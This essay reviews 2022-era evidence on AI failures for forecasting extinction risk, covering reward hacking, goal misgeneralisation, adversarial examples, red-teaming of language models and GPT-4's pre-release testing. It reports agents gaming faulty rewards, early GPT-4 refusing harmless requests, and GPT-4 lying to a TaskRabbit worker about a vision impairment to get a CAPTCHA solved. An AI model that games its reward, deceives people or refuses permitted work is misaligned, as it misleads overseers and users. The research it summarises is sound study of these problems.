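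In one experiment, DeepMind rewarded an agent for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. A second agent, which knew the order, was always present during training, and following it worked well. The researchers then replaced the second agent with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The first agent kept following and losing points, although it could observe the losses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a simpler case, in which an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had usually been during training.

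DeepMind's other example involved its language model Gopher. The researchers showed it ten exchanges in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. When they gave it sums with no unknowns, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?".

After describing these modest failures, Shah and colleagues raised a serious worry. A system that does what its designers want and a system that hides a different goal to avoid being penalised would behave identically in training, so good behaviour in training cannot show which one the designers have. But they also invited research into how likely goal misgeneralisation is in practice. If one of the leading laboratories did not know the rate, forecasters could not have got it from the published record, and the laboratory's staff probably had little more than an impression of it.

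### Does reward hacking get worse as agents improve?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the claim that better agents exploit faulty rewards more. They observed that researchers had often seen reward hacking but not studied it systematically. They used four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to Covid, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they defined a true objective and one or more faulty versions of it, with nine faulty versions in all. They trained agents on the faulty versions and scored them on the true objective, while increasing the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

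| Simulation | Fault in the reward | Did larger agents do worse on the true objective? | Was there a sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for accelerating | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near a merging point | Yes | Yes |
| Covid | Too little weight on health | No | No |
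| Covid | No account of political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

The clearest failure came in a traffic simulation where the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the slip road. Traffic on the motorway then flowed freely, so average speed rose even though the people in the stopped cars were stuck. Pan and colleagues call this abrupt change in behaviour a phase transition. It matters for forecasting because steady results from smaller agents give little warning of it.

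They also tried to detect the bad agents automatically, by comparing their actions with those of an agent that people had checked. Guessing would score 50%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. Reward hacking also occurred when the faulty and true rewards were strongly correlated, so a designer could not rule it out by checking that the two were correlated.

The findings are less alarming on closer inspection. The researchers built the faults deliberately, so five failures in nine does not show how often such failures would occur naturally. In the Covid simulation, the larger agent kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early. This counts as a failure only because the true objective included the political damage from imposing restrictions before people could see the need. The diabetes agent reduced patients' health risk, but at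 greater expense. A sceptic could reasonably accept only the three traffic cases as plain misbehaviour.

The "No" rows also include some failures. In Riverraid, longer training on the reward that underweighted smooth movement eventually lowered the true score, though using larger networks did not. Some agents trained with the shooting penalty exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without firing.

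Months before the forecasts closed, Pan and colleagues had nevertheless published evidence of the sort of trend that could justify a large revision. A forecaster who expected engineers to catch these faults as they appeared had reason to reconsider after reading about sudden changes and unreliable detectors. The agents were small and the tasks narrow, so it was less clear how far to reconsider.

### Optimising against a learned reward

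By 2022, AI companies were training language models on rewards learned from people's preferences instead of written by hand. They asked people which of two answers they preferred, trained a second model to predict those preferences, and used its predictions as the reward. This reward model only approximates what people want, so training too hard to raise its score can make the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They wrote that researchers had often observed it but had not measured it carefully, because collecting enough human judgements is expensive.

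They avoided the expense by replacing the human judges with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The gold model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used 90% of these choices to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers to score highly on a smaller model, while tracking the gold model's score. The gold model's score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score generally kept rising.

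One method of optimisation, best-of-n sampling, is to generate n answers and keep the one that the reward model rates highest. For this method the researchers found:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The coefficient α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, returns to zero when d is 5, and is negative beyond that. For reinforcement learning, the logarithm of d replaces d inside the brackets.

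Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, where it still predicted well. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so more optimisation was possible before the answers got worse. More preference data also helped. A commonly used penalty for moving too far from the original model had much the same effect as stopping the training early, and did not improve the best attainable trade-off.

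A better repair is to collect fresh human preferences from time to time and train a new reward model. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, and each stage follows the same formula from its new starting point, the total for reinforcement learning is

k × (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)) = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

The repair therefore adds β × d × log k to the gold score. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, so each round of feedback adds less than the one before. Gao and colleagues caution that the calculation assumes constant coefficients and must break down for very short stages.

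Unlike Pan and colleagues, they found little sign that bigger agents are worse. They compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found almost the same gap between the predicted and the gold score, with both models peaking at nearly the same distance. Two sizes only five times apart are a weak test, and the researchers thought neither model was capable enough to manipulate the reward model actively, so they warned against extrapolating to systems that are. Still, someone who read both papers in October 2022 would not have found it settled that reward hacking grows with capability.

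Engineers have not eliminated the problem since then. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) returns to the same question, and a paper it cites found, according to its title, that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking without eliminating it. That supports practitioners' presumed sense that repairs are partial, though a forecaster in 2022 could not have read the cited paper.

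### A list of harms and a list of loopholes

The AI Incident Database catalogues reports that AI systems caused harm. It now sorts incidents into seven areas of risk: discrimination and toxic content, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human–computer interaction, social and environmental harm, and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. Reward hacking belongs mainly in the last area.

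The boat race is *Incident 65* in the database, where the summary wrongly describes CoastRunners as a plane-racing game. The database's categories also fit the case badly. The entry lists OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and the harmed party, and it dates the failure to after deployment, although it happened in a research experiment. These categories make sense for a product that injures or misleads its users, but a loophole that researchers find in testing has no victim to record.

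Lists of reported harms show a forecaster which failures get past testing and who suffers from them, which helps in judging how well companies and regulators cope. But the number of reports depends partly on how many people use AI products and what journalists choose to cover. Krakovna's list is more useful for understanding why a system might pursue the wrong objective, but most of its cases harmed nobody. Neither kind of list shows how often reward hacking leads to serious harm, which a forecast of extinction needs to estimate.

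### What the lists leave out

Krakovna's list has no count of the experiments in which nothing went wrong. Its 62 cases would be a failure rate of about 3% if researchers had run 2,000 comparable projects, and 0.03% if they had run 200,000 (both totals are invented). With so many experiments over four decades, somebody could have compiled a list of this length whether the problem was minor or grave, so its existence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Finding the missing number doesn't depend on tacit knowledge, because laboratories keep logs of their training runs and someone could check a random sample of them for reward hacking. Until someone does, engineers' estimates will be skewed towards the cases that were strange enough to remember.

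Most entries in the list also describe a failure without recording how long the repair took or whether it held. In a hide-and-seek experiment, some agents ran away with a box forever unless the designers penalised them for leaving the play area, which sounds like an easy repair. The digital organisms, however, got past two versions of the same safeguard. Nobody has tallied which outcome is more common. Researchers could record most of a repair's history by counting attempts and relapses, as Collins proposed for physics. The judgement of when a fault has really gone might remain tacit, much like the Moscow physicist's sense of when to believe a reading.

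Failures in unpublished work are withheld knowledge, and Gao and colleagues refer to such work in two footnotes. They found that larger reward models needed about as much data as smaller ones before they began to improve, but noted that this contradicted "some other internal findings", which they did not describe. In one sentence of another footnote, they mention that optimised models in other experiments produced very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Outsiders cannot tell how many similar findings the company left unpublished, or whether those findings would have raised or lowered their estimates.

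Experience might still give researchers a feel for which rewards an agent will exploit. Pan and colleagues' nine faulty rewards would be a reasonable test, because larger agents failed on five and not on the other four. In a version of Collins's test, people who train agents and forecasters who do not could read the same material and descriptions of the nine set-ups, then predict the results.

The boat race gives some reason to doubt that the practitioners would do much better. OpenAI's researchers used the game's score as the reward and expected it to work. Krakovna and colleagues write that the mistaken assumptions behind such failures often concern details that never occurred to the designer. In those cases, the designer has no knowledge to pass on until the agent finds the loophole. Practitioners may have a stronger general expectation that some loophole exists, but that expectation is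 easy to put into words and was already in the DeepMind essay by 2020.

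## Brittleness: altered images, unstable training and a missed forecast

The public lists of reward hacking give no failure rate. Researchers have for years published failure rates for one form of brittleness, that of image-recognition programs, and in 2021 a group of generalist forecasters predicted how quickly those rates would improve. Another form, the instability of reinforcement learning, is harder to judge from papers because researchers seldom write up the training runs that fail.

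### How a small change fools a classifier

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns a label, such as "frog" or "lorry". Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of colour photographs in ten categories, are 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so each picture is 3,072 numbers. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would notice little or no difference.

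To measure how easily this happens, researchers set a bound on the change. The usual bound for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 steps, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. An attack program then searches the permitted changes for one that produces a wrong label. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after this search. The search can miss a harmful change, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the published figure.

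Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), according to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a label of their choice. In one demonstration they altered randomly chosen photographs until AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled every one an ostrich. The typical change to a colour value was less than 2 steps out of 255. They succeeded with every picture they tried, on every network they studied.

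Random noise caused far fewer errors than deliberate changes. When the researchers added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got about half of them right. It got none of the deliberately altered digits right, although those looked almost normal. The altered digits also caused errors in other networks, at rates between 2% and 87% depending on the pair of networks.

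A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only simple arithmetic. Consider a classifier that multiplies each number in the picture by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker raises every number that has a positive weight and lowers every number that has a negative one, each by the full allowance ε. If there are n numbers and the weights have an average size of m, then

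change in score = ε × m × n

With 3,072 numbers, an allowance of 8/255 and an invented average weight of 0.05, the attacker can move the score by about 4.8. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.09 (assuming weights of similar size). In a picture with twice as many pixels, the attacker can move the score twice as far without changing any pixel more.

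Neural networks are more complicated than this, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave similarly enough. Their attack works out whether raising or lowering each value would increase the network's error, then moves all the values at once in the directions that increase it. One network mislabelled 89.4% of the handwritten digits they altered, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adding altered pictures with the correct labels to the training data, a repair now called adversarial training, cut the error rate on altered digits to 17.9%.

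The errors that remained in 2014 have not disappeared, though a reader then could have expected them to within a few years. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers trained to resist attack. RobustBench tests them with a combination of four attacks. On CIFAR-10 with the bound of 8/255, the average robust accuracy of 98 models was 53.4%. The best model reached 75.3%, so it still misclassified almost a quarter of the pictures under attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar test with 100 categories, the average of 38 models was 32%.

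The newest models in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024. The exact record is uncertain because *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different team's model first in the same ranking.

The repair also makes models less accurate on unaltered pictures. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Bunzel found that the robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on such pictures than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. This matters to anyone who expects engineers to fix such faults as they arise. A company may know how to make its product harder to fool and still decide against it, because all its customers would notice the extra mistakes and most of them never meet an attacker.

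### The contest on Hypermind

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who later helped measure how larger agents exploit faulty rewards, set up a forecasting contest with his research group on Hypermind, a platform that recruits forecasters and pays them for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks, or standard tests, by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares their point estimates with the first year's results.

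| Benchmark | What it measures | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Labelling pictures under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

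The professional forecasters underestimated progress on all three tests of capability and overestimated it on the test of robustness. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, because it suggested that AI systems' capabilities were improving quickly and their safety properties slowly. The forecasters knew of the fault and could easily look up past scores on RobustBench, but they underestimated how hard the fault would be to fix. This is roughly the mistake that superforecasters make, according to the tacit-knowledge explanation.

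The evidence is weak, though. A miss of 3.8 points is small, and the result fell within the forecasters' 90% range, unlike the results for MATH and MMLU. The contrast with mathematics also depends on timing. The 50.3% score on MATH came out on the day the forecasts resolved. In his follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt says that this result raised the record from 7% to 50%. If the forecasts had resolved a day earlier, the forecasters would have overestimated progress in mathematics as well, since they had predicted 12.7%.

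Robust accuracy also kept improving. *Initial Query*, a page on the researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, includes an older copy of the RobustBench ranking as part of a test question for language models. The top two entries in that copy are papers from 2023, with 71.1% and 70.7%. The level that the forecasters expected in June 2022 therefore seems to have arrived about a year late.

Weak incentives could explain some of the errors. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 spread over four years, or about $20 per person per question. Steinhardt tested this by paying around $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. The score that systems had reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. These better-paid forecasters still underestimated progress in mathematics,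 but nobody ran the same test for robustness.

The larger gap is that no AI researchers entered comparable forecasts for the robustness benchmark. In 2022 Steinhardt believed that the median machine learning researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. He had been surprised by how much progress they predicted in mathematics, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was too hard to be a useful test. He partly reversed this view a year later, when the XPT's AI experts appeared to have forecast MATH and MMLU better than its superforecasters. An XPT participant had cited the Hypermind results as a warning. But the follow-up did not score the robustness forecasts. People who had spent years trying to build robust classifiers might have predicted 66% or 67% for June 2022, or they might have been as optimistic as the other forecasters.

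Even a correct sense of this stubbornness would not by itself move an extinction forecast far. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks robustness research is equally likely to keep up with capabilities or lag behind, and puts the risk of extinction at 0.2% if it keeps up and 0.56% if it lags. The overall risk is then 0.38%, the superforecasters' median. Suppose also that a disappointing year is twice as probable if the research is lagging. After one such year, the forecaster should raise the chance of lagging to two thirds, which raises the extinction estimate only to 0.44%. To reach 3%, the forecaster would also have to believe that the risk if research lags is much higher than 0.56%, and a benchmark score cannot establish that.

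### Training runs that fail by chance

The robustness scores measure finished classifiers, but reinforcement learning can also be brittle during training. A training run depends on many random choices, including the network's starting values and the agent's early moves. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so two runs with the same program and settings but different seeds can turn out differently.

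*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes how much this matters in practice. Alex Irpan, who was then working on robots at Google, gives the example of a very small problem in which an agent must balance a pendulum upright, with three numbers as input and one as output. After fixing every bug in his program, he ran it ten times with different seeds. Seven runs worked and three failed, which he says counts as success in this field.

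Bugs are hard to find when even a correct program fails 30% of the time. If a broken program always fails, a single failed run is only 3.3 times more probable with a broken program than with a correct one, so a careful programmer would still be unsure. Three failures in a row are 37 times more probable, but they take three times as long to collect. The settings may also be wrong, and each setting worth testing needs several runs. Irpan contrasts this with ordinary training on labelled examples, where he would take a 30% failure rate as near-certain proof of a bug.

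Irpan had expected to spend two or three weeks reproducing one published algorithm, but it took him six. The algorithm's main author was an intern in the same organisation and could answer his questions. The builders of the TEA laser had succeeded through this kind of contact. It may have helped Irpan too, but he still had several software bugs that the instability made hard to notice. He quotes a similar account from Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI. Karpathy had a cluster of fast processors and regular lunches with experienced friends, but still needed about six weeks to write a version of a standard method that worked half the time.

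Irpan also summarises *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, a 2017 paper in which Peter Henderson and colleagues measured this instability. They found that two programs for the same algorithm can perform differently with identical settings, and that multiplying the reward by a constant can change the results considerably. They also warned that five random seeds, a common number in published work, may be too few. Selecting runs carefully can make a difference due to luck look statistically significant. Any forecaster in 2022 could have learned from this that some published successes owed more to chance than they appeared to.

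Agents that train successfully can still fail with unfamiliar partners or opponents. Irpan recounts an experiment in which researchers trained pairs of agents to play laser tag, using five different random seeds. Agents that trained together learned to approach and shoot each other. When the researchers matched agents from different runs, this behaviour broke down, although the runs differed only in their seed.

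### What Irpan's readers learn

Irpan's essay gives the number of attempts, the time lost and the proportion of runs that failed, the kind of detail Collins wished physicists would publish. The list of reward-hacking cases doesn't show how common reward hacking is, but Irpan calls it the exception and says that an agent much more often settles into a poor habit early in training and never leaves it. One of his simulated runners, for example, learned to travel on its back.

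He also explains that outsiders get the wrong impression because positive results make good stories, while the negative results that researchers run into most often do not. He had several times watched people take up the method after reading about recent successes, and he says they all underestimated its difficulty. This is direct testimony that the published record misleads even interested and technically able readers. But Irpan published the testimony, so a forecaster could have corrected for the bias without training an agent.

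Practitioners may also leave things out because they seem too obvious to mention, which Collins calls mismatched salience. Irpan admits that OpenAI's post on the boat race annoyed him at first, because everyone in his field knew that agents do strange things when the reward is wrong. He changed his mind when he found that the boat race was still the most compelling video of the problem.

Irpan's writing probably does not convey all of his skill. He says that early "signs of life" show that a run is on the right track, but a reader would have to watch many runs to recognise them well. Guessing whether a failure comes from a bug or from bad luck takes the same practice. A forecaster could do without these skills if a table showed how often training fails and whether the rate is falling.

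The essay gives no such table. It describes one researcher's experience up to early 2018, along with colleagues' stories that he labels as second-hand. It also went out of date. Two years later, Tessler wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan raised, and pointed to methods that need less data and agents that cope with unfamiliar settings. A forecaster who read both in 2022 would have found two confident practitioners who disagreed, and no agreed measurement for choosing between them. Someone training agents that year might have known who was closer to the truth.

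Irpan was tired of stories about superhuman machines that destroy the world in pursuit of a trivial goal, and thought that present-day failures showed the problem with bad rewards well enough. He concluded that reinforcement learning would not solve most people's problems yet, though he expected it to improve. Long experience with failing systems can evidently make a person doubt what AI can do, which makes a low estimate of extinction risk more natural.

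### Does brittleness make AI more dangerous or less?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an analysis by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, sets out both interpretations. It appeared four months after the tournament's forecasts closed, but most of the facts it relied on were older.

Brittleness could make advanced AI more dangerous because many plans for making it safe use one AI system to train or check another, as when a reward model scores a language model's answers. If the checking system has blind spots, training can push the main system towards bad behaviour that still scores well, much as an attack program finds the pixels that fool a classifier. FAR.AI's researchers worry less about blind spots in the main system if its aims are right. They knew of no AI system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

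The opposite argument is that a program that can be made to call anything an ostrich has only what FAR.AI called "a facsimile of intelligence". On this view, machines able to transform the world are decades away, and by the time they arrive they will understand things well enough to lack such faults. FAR.AI's researchers considered this plausible but were deeply uncertain about it. Their experiment with KataGo, a superhuman Go program, gave evidence against the idea that ability cures brittleness. They trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat KataGo in 97% of games by exploiting the program's weaknesses. Go is a single narrow task, so a more general system might still be less brittle.

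A sceptic can argue instead that an unreliable machine would fail at anything as complicated as killing everyone. If a plan has 100 steps and the machine gets each one right 95% of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes, the plan works about 0.6% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it works about 90% of the time. The argument therefore depends on how reliable machines become in ordinary conditions, which robust accuracy does not measure. An ordinary classifier can label 99.5% of unaltered pictures correctly and still fail on nearly all of them once an attacker alters them.

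Unstable training offers little protection either, because developers can discard the runs that fail. Irpan imagines a finance company that trains a trading agent with three random seeds. One version loses 2% of revenue, one makes no difference and one gains 2%, so the company uses the best. Failed runs use up time and computing power, which may delay dangerous systems, but the system that is finally used may still be reliable. Brittleness would protect people more directly if they could stop a dangerous system by exploiting one of its blind spots, though they would have to find a suitable one in time.

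Which case a person finds stronger depends partly on when they expect transformative AI. FAR.AI's researchers thought that people who expect it late would be more inclined to see brittleness as a sign of shallow intelligence, while those who expect it soon would doubt that anyone could fix the problem in time. They gave a 20% chance that researchers will solve brittleness before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that they will solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never will. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system was 14 years later than the experts'. The same papers on brittleness could therefore have lowered a typical superforecaster's estimate of the risk and raised a typical expert's, even if both had read and understood them all.

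## Language models in 2022: published and withheld misbehaviour

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can then write text of its own. By October 2022, outsiders could study the faults of language models more easily than those of any other AI systems, although the public list of reward-hacking cases had only one entry about a language model. Researchers had published failure rates, one company had released nearly 39,000 records of people trying to make its models misbehave, and OpenAI let the public use GPT-3 for a few dollars. The laboratories also had models that the public could not use, including GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training during the tournament.

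### False statements and ignored instructions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gives at least two reasons why language models state falsehoods. A model may not have learned enough from its training text, as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). Or it may have learned the text so well that it repeats mistakes people often make in writing. Larger models learn their training text better, so they should make fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second.

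To test this, Lin and her co-authors wrote 817 questions, on subjects such as health and law, that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. They counted an answer as truthful if it said nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with an added instruction that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% of a sample. The gap was wider when answers also had to be informative, with the model at 21% and the person at 87%.

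The largest models were generally the least truthful. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but useless answer about not being able to see anything, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that did not involve misconceptions, which supports the explanation that models learn false answers by imitating human text.

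A forecaster had reasons not to read too much into these results. Lin and colleagues had chosen 437 of the questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 and dropping those it consistently got right, so its score does not measure how often it was wrong in ordinary use. Small models were truthful partly because they said little. The researchers also suggested, as a remedy, training models to do something other than imitate text from the web.

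OpenAI was already working on such a remedy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) noted that predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from doing what a user wants. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers. The researchers trained GPT-3 first on the examples and then against a reward model based on the rankings.

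The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the source, GPT-3 invented material 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. InstructGPT still accepted false premises, and offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

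A forecaster who expected engineers to fix AI's faults could point out that one project had halved how often the model made things up. If each later project halved the rate again, three more would bring it below 3%, though the study doesn't show that progress would continue at that pace. A worried reader could point to the results on abusive language. InstructGPT produced about 25% less of it than GPT-3 when the researchers asked for respectful text, and no less when they gave no such instruction. When they asked for abuse, it produced much more than GPT-3, because the training had made it better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

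Companies have long since replaced these models. The remedy, training on human feedback, also kept working for a time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was only slightly better than its predecessor on Lin and colleagues' questions before this training, and much better afterwards.

### Abuse, and how often it happens

In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave so that its developer can find and fix the faults before users encounter them. Two laboratories published large red-teaming studies in 2022.

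In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) used the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher both to write test questions and, with different instructions, to answer them as a chatbot. A separate program classified the replies as offensive or not. Of 500,000 questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. When the researchers rewarded the question-writing model for provoking such replies, the rate rose above 40%. However, 78% of the new questions contained the same word, so most of them targeted the same weakness.

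Both tests used the same chatbot, but its failure rate depended on who was asking, and neither figure is an estimate of the rate ordinary users would have seen. Perez and colleagues also warned that programs for detecting harmful text are often inaccurate or biased. Their chatbot had other faults not included in a count of insults, such as repeating private material from its training text and giving out real phone numbers as its own.

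For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, hired 324 crowdworkers to talk to its models and try to draw out harmful replies. The models came in three sizes and in four types that differed in their safety measures. Anthropic released the records of all 38,961 attempts in late summer 2022, so forecasters could read how the models behaved even though only Anthropic's staff and contractors could use them.

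In earlier work, Anthropic had reduced abusive output on a fixed set of test questions by showing a model 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The same method made no significant difference against crowdworkers who were trying to defeat it. Models trained with human feedback resisted these attacks better, and by the main automatic measure, larger ones were harder to attack. The crowdworkers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with model size.

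Even the success rate was uncertain. Crowdworkers reported success in roughly 35% of attempts, but Ganguli and colleagues then asked three other people to rate a sample of the conversations. Agreement between the crowdworker and the three new raters was low, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. It was 0.49 when they only had to separate success from failure.

By October 2022, there was published evidence that larger models imitated misconceptions more than smaller ones did. There was also evidence that, under attack, larger models behaved better than smaller ones if they had been trained on human feedback, and no differently if they had not. As with reward hacking, the published evidence did not settle whether misbehaviour grows with capability, and there is little sign that the laboratories knew either. According to *Predictability and Surprise in Large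 Generative Models* (2022), developers could predict a large model's average error on its training text but not its specific abilities or outputs.

### An afternoon with GPT-3

Besides reading about language models, forecasters could try one themselves. Developers had been using GPT-3 since 2020, and by March 2021 they numbered in the "tens of thousands", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. New users at first had to apply and wait, but OpenAI dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries on 18 November 2021, seven months before the tournament began (OpenAI, 2021). New users then needed only an email address to start, according to *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021). OpenAI also provided a web page where users could type to the model directly.

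OpenAI charged by the token, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word. On 1 September 2022 it cut the price of the most powerful version from 6 cents to 2 cents per thousand tokens. If a question and its answer took 500 tokens together, 100 questions would have cost $3 before the cut and $1 after it. Analytics India Magazine reported that new users also got $18 of free credit, enough for 600 such questions even at the old price.

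Within a few hours, a user could see GPT-3 state falsehoods fluently, ignore part of an instruction, or change its answer when the wording of a question changed. OpenAI sold four versions of increasing power, so a forecaster could have asked each one the mirror question. Customers could also adapt a version by training it further on their own examples. The division between people who only read about models and people who train them was therefore less sharp than the tacit-knowledge explanation implies.

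Developers see how each fix affects the rest of the system, which users of the finished product do not. Training GPT-3 on human feedback lowered its scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues tried a stronger penalty for departing from the original model, but this did not fully restore the scores and lowered the reward model's ratings of the answers. Mixing in some of the original training text worked better. OpenAI found that an early version of GPT-4 had become too cautious and refused harmless requests, such as one about where to buy cheap cigarettes. The company added further rewards for refusing only when appropriate.

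Developers who spend months on such problems learn to expect that fixing one fault will create or expose another. The examples show that they can also put much of this knowledge into words. Papers tend to omit the remedies that failed, as Irpan had complained about reinforcement learning. Forecasters could read a record of those too, if developers wrote one.

Some of what developers know does look like the laser builders' skill. OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 list 24 people under "training run babysitting" for the main stage of training, which means keeping a very large run going. OpenAI also notes that outside experts had trouble getting the behaviour they were looking for from the raw model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. These experts specialised in the relevant risks but lacked practice with that sort of model. Ganguli and colleagues similarly found that some crowdworkers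 were much better than others at provoking harmful replies.

Provoking a failure may well take tacit skill, but a forecaster without that skill can read the resulting transcript. The case for tacit knowledge would need some judgement that the transcript does not convey, such as how close the model came to doing something worse.

### What the GPT-4 testers knew

GPT-4 is the best-documented case of a laboratory knowing things in October 2022 that the public did not. The dates below come from OpenAI's report and the accompanying system card, which describes the model's risks and the company's precautions.

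| Date | Event | Time from the close of XPT forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training, and OpenAI begins to recruit outside testers | 61 to 91 days before |
| 31 October 2022 | XPT forecasts close | – |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 and publishes its findings | 134 days after |

OpenAI gives only the month in which training ended, so the delay before publication was between 195 and 225 days. The company says it spent six months of that time on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, partly because it worried that a hasty release would push competitors to cut corners.

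The testing involved more than 50 outside experts in fields including AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), cybersecurity, biological risk and nuclear risk. They found that early versions of GPT-4 could give more detailed help with illegal or harmful activities than previous models. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire money and other resources without human help. In these preliminary tests it could not, but the versions tested were less capable than the one OpenAI released.

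In one well-known episode from those tests, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

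None of this knowledge was tacit. The testers reported their findings to OpenAI in words, and OpenAI used them to retrain the model. In March 2023 a reader with no experience of language models could understand what had happened with the TaskRabbit worker. The same reader didn't know about it in October 2022 because the people who knew had not published it. Even after the release, OpenAI cited competition and safety in declining to disclose the model's size, training data, training method and the computing power used, although someone could write these facts on a single page.

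It is not known whether any of the XPT's experts had used GPT-4 before the forecasts closed. Some may have, since OpenAI's testers and the tournament's experts came from similar fields. OpenAI also recruited forecasters with good competition records to predict how the timing and publicity of GPT-4's release would affect the pace of AI development, but it does not say when. If any of these forecasters were also XPT superforecasters, the withheld knowledge was not confined to the experts.

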